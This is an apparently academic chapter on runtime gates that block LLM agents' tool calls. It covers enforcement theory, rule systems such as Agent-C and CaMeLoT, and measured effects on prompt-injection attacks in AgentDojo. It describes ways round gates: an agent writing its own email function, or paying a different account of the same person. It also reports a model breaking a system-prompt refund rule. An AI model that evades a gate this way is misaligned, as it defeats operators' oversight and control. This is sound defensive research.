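A monitor that only watches can report every breach of the daily transfer cap, but only after the money has left the account. A gate has to stop the transfer before it happens, so it must decide with less information than a monitor that can wait. Each time it blocks an action, it may also change what the agent does next.

### Acting before the violation is complete

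*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors that flag violations from monitors that prevent them. An enforcement monitor sits between the system and its surroundings and can suppress the system's actions or insert its own. Cassar also describes runtime adaptation, in which the monitor may let a violation happen and then limit its effects. For example, it might cut off the assistant's access to the bank after one excessive transfer.

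A gate applies the same test as a detection monitor, but before the action executes. In the earlier example, Ana has received €300 under a daily cap of €500, so the gate blocks the further transfer of €250 and the bad prefix never occurs.

The monitor must decide whether to block an action using only facts available before the action. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks conditions on a tool call's arguments before the call and conditions on its result after the tool returns. If the monitor has no access to an email's contents until the assistant opens it, it can't enforce "never open an email that contains malicious instructions", but it can still block what the assistant tries to do afterwards.

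A gate also has no power over events that the agent doesn't control, such as the passing of time. If the assistant must confirm each payment within one minute, the gate can block everything else the assistant tries to do, but it can't make the assistant send the confirmation.

Some rule systems do not support blocking. In *VIGIL* (2026), a rule can require one step to come before another and both to use the same value, but it can only flag violations.

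### Stopping a run and holding actions back

In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a property, the monitor must stop every run that would violate it and never stop an acceptable one.

1. Take any violating trajectory. The monitor stops it after some finite prefix, just before the next action.
2. The decision depends only on that prefix and that action, so the monitor would stop every trajectory that begins in the same way.
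3. The monitor never stops an acceptable trajectory, so no acceptable trajectory begins in this way.
4. The prefix and the next action together therefore form a bad prefix. Since this holds for every violating trajectory, the property is a safety property.

In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action and insert it later, once it is safe. This lets it enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", a property with no bad prefixes.

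| The assistant proposes | Actions on hold | Actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | none |
| read | pay, read | none |
| confirm | none | pay, read, confirm |

If the assistant never sends the confirmation, the payment never takes place, so there is no unconfirmed payment. If it sends the confirmation, all three actions take effect in their original order.

The properties that edit automata can enforce in this way are called renewal properties. An infinite trajectory satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes would be acceptable if the run ended there. Every safety property is a renewal property. The payment rule is also a renewal property if a single confirmation covers all earlier payments, because every prefix that ends with a confirmation is then acceptable.

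The rule stops being a renewal property if each payment needs its own confirmation. Suppose the assistant always makes the next payment before confirming the previous one. It eventually confirms every payment, but at least one is always unconfirmed. If the monitor waits for a prefix in which every payment is confirmed, it holds the actions back forever. If it releases some of them earlier, the assistant may stop and leave a payment unconfirmed.

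Holding actions back also has practical limits. If "confirm" means a receipt from the bank, the bank can't send it while the monitor is holding the payment. An agent such as Codex waits for the result of each tool call before it continues, so the monitor would have to return a placeholder for a payment that hasn't happened.

### What a gate can enforce

Ray studies gates for actions that nobody can undo. Each time the agent proposes an action, the gate must allow it, block it or replace it before the agent proposes another. Ray requires two things of a gate:

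- It is sound if the actions that take effect satisfy the property, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is transparent if it never blocks, changes or delays any action in an acceptable sequence of proposals.

By Ray's theorem, a gate can meet both conditions if and only if the property is a safety property and a program can decide whether any given prefix is bad. The theorem assumes that at least one trajectory satisfies the property and that labels such as "contains personal data" are always correct. If the gate's memory consists of particular kinds of registers and counters, the gate must also be able to recognise the bad prefixes using only that memory.

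One direction of the proof works as it does for the exact monitors of Amer and colleagues, with the gate running the program that recognises bad prefixes before each action. The other direction shows why no gate can enforce a property that isn't a safety property:

1. Such a property has a violating trajectory x with no bad prefix, so an acceptable trajectory could still follow from any point on x.
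2. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one by one. At each step, the gate has seen exactly what it would have seen at the start of some acceptable trajectory.
3. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in the acceptable case. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it allows the action on x too.
4. The gate therefore allows every action of x, and the run violates the property.

For the payment rule, x could be one payment followed by reading emails forever. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an assistant that would have confirmed the payment next. If the gate allows the payment, it can't undo it when no confirmation follows. An edit automaton avoids this choice by waiting, but Ray's transparency condition rules out waiting.

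Ray's written definition of soundness is too weak for this proof. It requires only that no bad prefix takes effect. Since x has no bad prefix, a gate that allows everything would count as sound for the payment rule. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite run that takes effect to satisfy the property, as the definition above does.

Giving the gate other powers doesn't extend the range of properties it can enforce. A gate that makes random choices is still limited to safety properties if it has to be sound and transparent with probability 1. Replacing actions doesn't help with the payment rule either, because a different action breaks transparency and an equivalent payment leaves the original problem in place. Replacement can make enforcement less disruptive, however. If a €250 transfer would exceed the cap, the gate could send the €200 that the cap still allows instead of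 blocking the transfer.

Ray counts asking a person to approve an action as a replacement if the person always chooses a safe action. Ray's proofs don't cover people who make mistakes. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents can generate more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a run may already contain a violation by the time the request arrives.

By the theorem, a gate can exactly enforce the assistant's transfer cap and the ban on sending after revocation. It can enforce the rule on personal data only as well as the labels allow. It can't enforce eventual confirmation or infinitely many inbox checks.

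The gate can enforce confirmation within ten steps. If nine actions follow a payment without confirming it, the gate blocks everything except a confirmation. If the assistant never sends one, it can never act again. The payment then remains unconfirmed, which the operator may not expect, but there is no bad prefix because no tenth action has taken place.

### Rule systems for language-model agents

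Several recent systems let an operator write rules that a program checks while the agent works. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a rule language for agents that write code, control robots or drive cars. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which focuses on the order of tool calls. TemporalGuard, by Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled, applies temporal logic to conversations. Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general framework in which a policy is a function of the agent's whole path so far.

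| System | Form of a rule | When it checks | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A triggering event, conditions and a response | When the event occurs | If a transfer exceeds €200, ask the user first |
| Agent-C | One call must come before or after another, with conditions on arguments, results and stored data | While the model writes a tool call | Identify the customer before opening an order, and check that the order is theirs |
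| TemporalGuard | A formula about the conversation so far | During the conversation | Reveal account details only if the user has identified themselves |
| Policies on paths | A function that returns a probability of violation | Before each action | Treat an outside email as riskier if the assistant has read confidential data |

All four kinds of rule depend only on the past and the present event, so a gate that blocks every action that breaks such a rule enforces a safety property. The systems therefore differ mainly in which facts a rule can use and how easily an operator can write it. None of them lets a gate enforce a requirement that something eventually happens.

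An AgentSpec rule can trigger a milder response than blocking, such as asking the user to confirm or making the agent review its own action. In Ray's classification, AgentSpec enforces exactly the safety properties that its rules can represent, as long as a program can check the rules' conditions without error.

**Agent-C** translates its rules into logical formulas. When the model proposes a tool call, an automated solver checks whether the record of the run would still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate another call, penalising a repeat of the rejected one, until a call passes or it reaches a retry limit. With open models, it can reject part of a call, such as a single argument. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C makes their models regenerate the whole call.

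Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table compares Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's outputs against written policies. The middle column shows the average over open models, and the last column shows results for one of them, Qwen3-32B, on the shop tasks.

| Safeguard | Conformance to the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
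|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance from 77.4% to 100% and its task completion rate from 71.8% to 75.2%. It raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. The completion rates rose partly because a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules. A sound gate that enforces the same rules the test measures should reach 100% conformance. AgentSpec may have scored lower partly because its rule language, according to Kamath and colleagues, can't express conditions on the data that tools store, such as who owns an order.

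The results also show that a written instruction can be unreliable. The system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. Without a gate, it still tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account when the customer asked.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a trajectory. TemporalGuard turns each message into true-or-false statements, such as "the user has given a name", and checks formulas about the past of the conversation. The logic can't express rates, such as the share of messages with some feature over a period. A wrong translation of a message into statements can also produce a wrong verdict, even if the logic is correct.

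Formulas about the past suit a gate because the prefix alone determines whether they are true. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses three past-time operators:

- "Previous" means that something held at the preceding relevant event.
- "Once" means that a matching event occurred at some earlier point.
- "Since" means that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event.

The third requirement becomes "never send if the user has once revoked access". The gate needs only one bit of memory for this, which it sets when the user revokes access. "No logout since the last login" also needs one bit, which a login sets and a logout clears. *LEANGUARD* can apply operators such as "once" and "since" to a single customer or order, so that reading one order doesn't count as having read another. It checks its proofs when the policy is built and needs no new proof for each tool call.

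**Policies on paths.** Kaptein and colleagues' policy function takes as input the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, which can include what other agents have done. Suppose a bank has to keep its advisers' confidential information from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each agent may have followed its own rules, and only a monitor with access to both paths can detect the breach.

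The framework also covers two familiar controls, access control and prompts. Access control is a policy that ignores the path, so it can forbid all outside email but can't forbid it only after the agent has read confidential data. A prompt changes how likely each path is but doesn't evaluate any of them, so it can't stop an action. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments. An organisation that uses the framework would still have to find the probabilities and decide which are high enough to justify blocking an action, so it would face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as any fallible judge.

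### Obligations that are still open

A system can still partly enforce rules about the future. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted behaviour as a set of allowed sequences and permits a call if the run could still complete one of them after that call. If the allowed sequence is "pay, confirm", *Sapien* permits the payment because a confirmation may follow. It can't ensure that the confirmation happens, so it enforces only the safety part of the rule.

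ContrAgent uses one set of rules both to block actions and to grade finished runs. Under the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", it blocks nothing after a payment, since a confirmation may still come. If the session ends without one, it marks the run as a failure. Xiao and colleagues prove that for safety properties, a finished run fails exactly when it contains a point at which ContrAgent would have blocked an action, provided that the rule's assumptions about the environment hold.

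Another solution is to check the agent's plan before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes its whole plan as a short program. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite graph of possible steps and uses model checking to examine every path. It can reject a plan that opens a security ticket but never resolves or escalates it, even though no single call breaks a rule.

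In a test with seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The other six had missing later steps or steps in the wrong order, which CaMeL's checks on individual calls don't cover.

CaMeLoT can do this because it has a model of what the agent will do, as in white-box verification. There is no such model for an agent that decides each step after seeing the last result. The check ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it may reject a safe plan because of a path that could never occur. It also treats tools as black boxes, so it can show that the plan calls "confirm" but not that the call will succeed.

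### A gate enforces only the rules it has

Even a perfectly sound gate stops only the harmful actions that its rules identify. For this reason, *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) states that a framework for runtime constraints is not a safety guarantee. In a simulated purchasing task, the system executed no forbidden actions when its tests were exact. When Besanson added errors to the tests or made the enforcement fail, violations increased with the error rate.

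For example, after the gate enforces the transfer cap by blocking a second transfer to Ana, the assistant could send the money to another of her accounts. If the rule identifies recipients by account number, the gate allows this. An operator who wants the cap to apply to each person must define recipients as people in the rule and give the gate a way to link accounts to their owners.

A gate also has to cover every route to an action. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that can run code and writes its own function for sending email. If the gate checks only the official email tool, the agent can use its own function to send messages unchecked.

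### Why blocking changes the statistics

When a gate blocks a call, the agent may give up, ask the user, repeat the call or try something else. Recordings of ungated runs contain none of these reactions, so error rates measured on them may not hold once the gate is on.

Ray shows this with two systems, A and B, that each take at most two steps. In both, the first action is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so the gate can't distinguish violations from acceptable actions. Without a gate, A and B behave identically.

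A and B differ only after a block. If the gate blocks the first action, A's second action is harmless, while B's is a new violation with probability p. Suppose q is 10% and p is 30%.

| Gate | Chance of a violation in A | Chance of a violation in B | Acceptable actions blocked in A | Acceptable actions blocked in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the first action | 0% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
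| Blocks both actions | 0% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The last two columns are averages per run. Blocking the first action removes all risk in A but triples it in B. Preventing every violation requires blocking at least 0.9 acceptable actions per run in A and 1.6 in B. Without a gate, both systems produce exactly the same data, so the operator cannot tell which one they have, however much ungated data they collect.

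If the operator knows how the agent reacts, the best gate can be calculated. Ray derives the rule that it should block an action when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the weight given to a violation, and w is the penalty for blocking an acceptable action. Γ is how much worse the rest of the run is expected to be after a block than after an approval. If the agent's future behaviour doesn't depend on the decision, Γ is zero and the rule is an ordinary threshold on p. If blocking tends to lead to worse behaviour, Γ is positive and the gate should block less readily.

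The best gate may also need to remember what it blocked. In another of Ray's examples, the agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. It is a violation with probability 80% if its score is high and 20% if its score is low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score and is a violation with probability 60% if the first score was high and 2% if the first score was low. The table shows the lowest cost at which each kind of gate can keep the chance of a violation at or below 5%.

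| Information the gate uses | Acceptable proposals blocked per run |
|---|---|
| Current score only | 1.14 |
| Current score and step number | 0.86 |
| Everything so far | 0.55 |

The gate with full memory blocks every high-scoring proposal and its follow-up. It also blocks about 65% of the low-scoring first proposals but always allows their follow-ups. The other gates can't distinguish the two kinds of follow-up, so they have to block many harmless ones.

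An agent's reaction to being blocked can also help it finish the task. When Agent-C rejects an attempt to open an order too early, the model can identify the customer first and then continue. This may explain part of the rise in completed tasks, which would not have been predictable from recordings of ungated runs.

### Runs with the gate on

Ray measured the effect of real gates by running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the AgentDojo tasks with and without gates. A judge scored each proposed tool call, and the gate dropped the call if its score reached a threshold. Each setting covered 949 episodes.

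| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 0.254 |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 0.243 |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 0.180 |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but much of its blocking had no benefit. In the office-work tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of the calls in these tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant overall.

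It is also unclear how much of the reduction came from the judge's ability to recognise attacks. If the stricter gate had blocked calls at random, matching the share it actually blocked in each group of tasks, about 14 attacks would have remained assuming each needed one call to succeed, and about five assuming each needed two. Four actually remained. This comparison is rough because it ignores retries.

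To compare individual episodes, Ray reran the 389 in which attacks could succeed. Attacks succeeded in 38 episodes without a gate and in nine with the stricter gate. Four episodes were in both groups, so 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. When the lighter gate was compared with no gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it.

Ray concludes that blocking an action can lead the agent onto a path where a different attack succeeds. However, chance may account for some of these cases. The same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first ungated run and 38 in the second, so results varied even without blocking. Comparing the two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many episodes to expect to change outcome by chance.

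As a judge of fixed examples in Ray's earlier test, Gemma-2-9B separated attackers' goals from users' requests fairly well, but it did not make a good gate. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a difference that chance could explain. The share of completed tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.33. Feedback may not be the only reason it did worse as a gate, because the earlier test used bare instructions and the gate had to score tool calls.

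A gate can also make thresholds calibrated on past runs unreliable, because the agent may start proposing violations that don't resemble the calibration data. An operator can test for this by running the same tasks in a sandbox with the gate off and on, and repeating the ungated runs to measure ordinary variation. Ray recommends reporting whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked an action, since an agent that receives an explanation may react differently from one whose call disappears.
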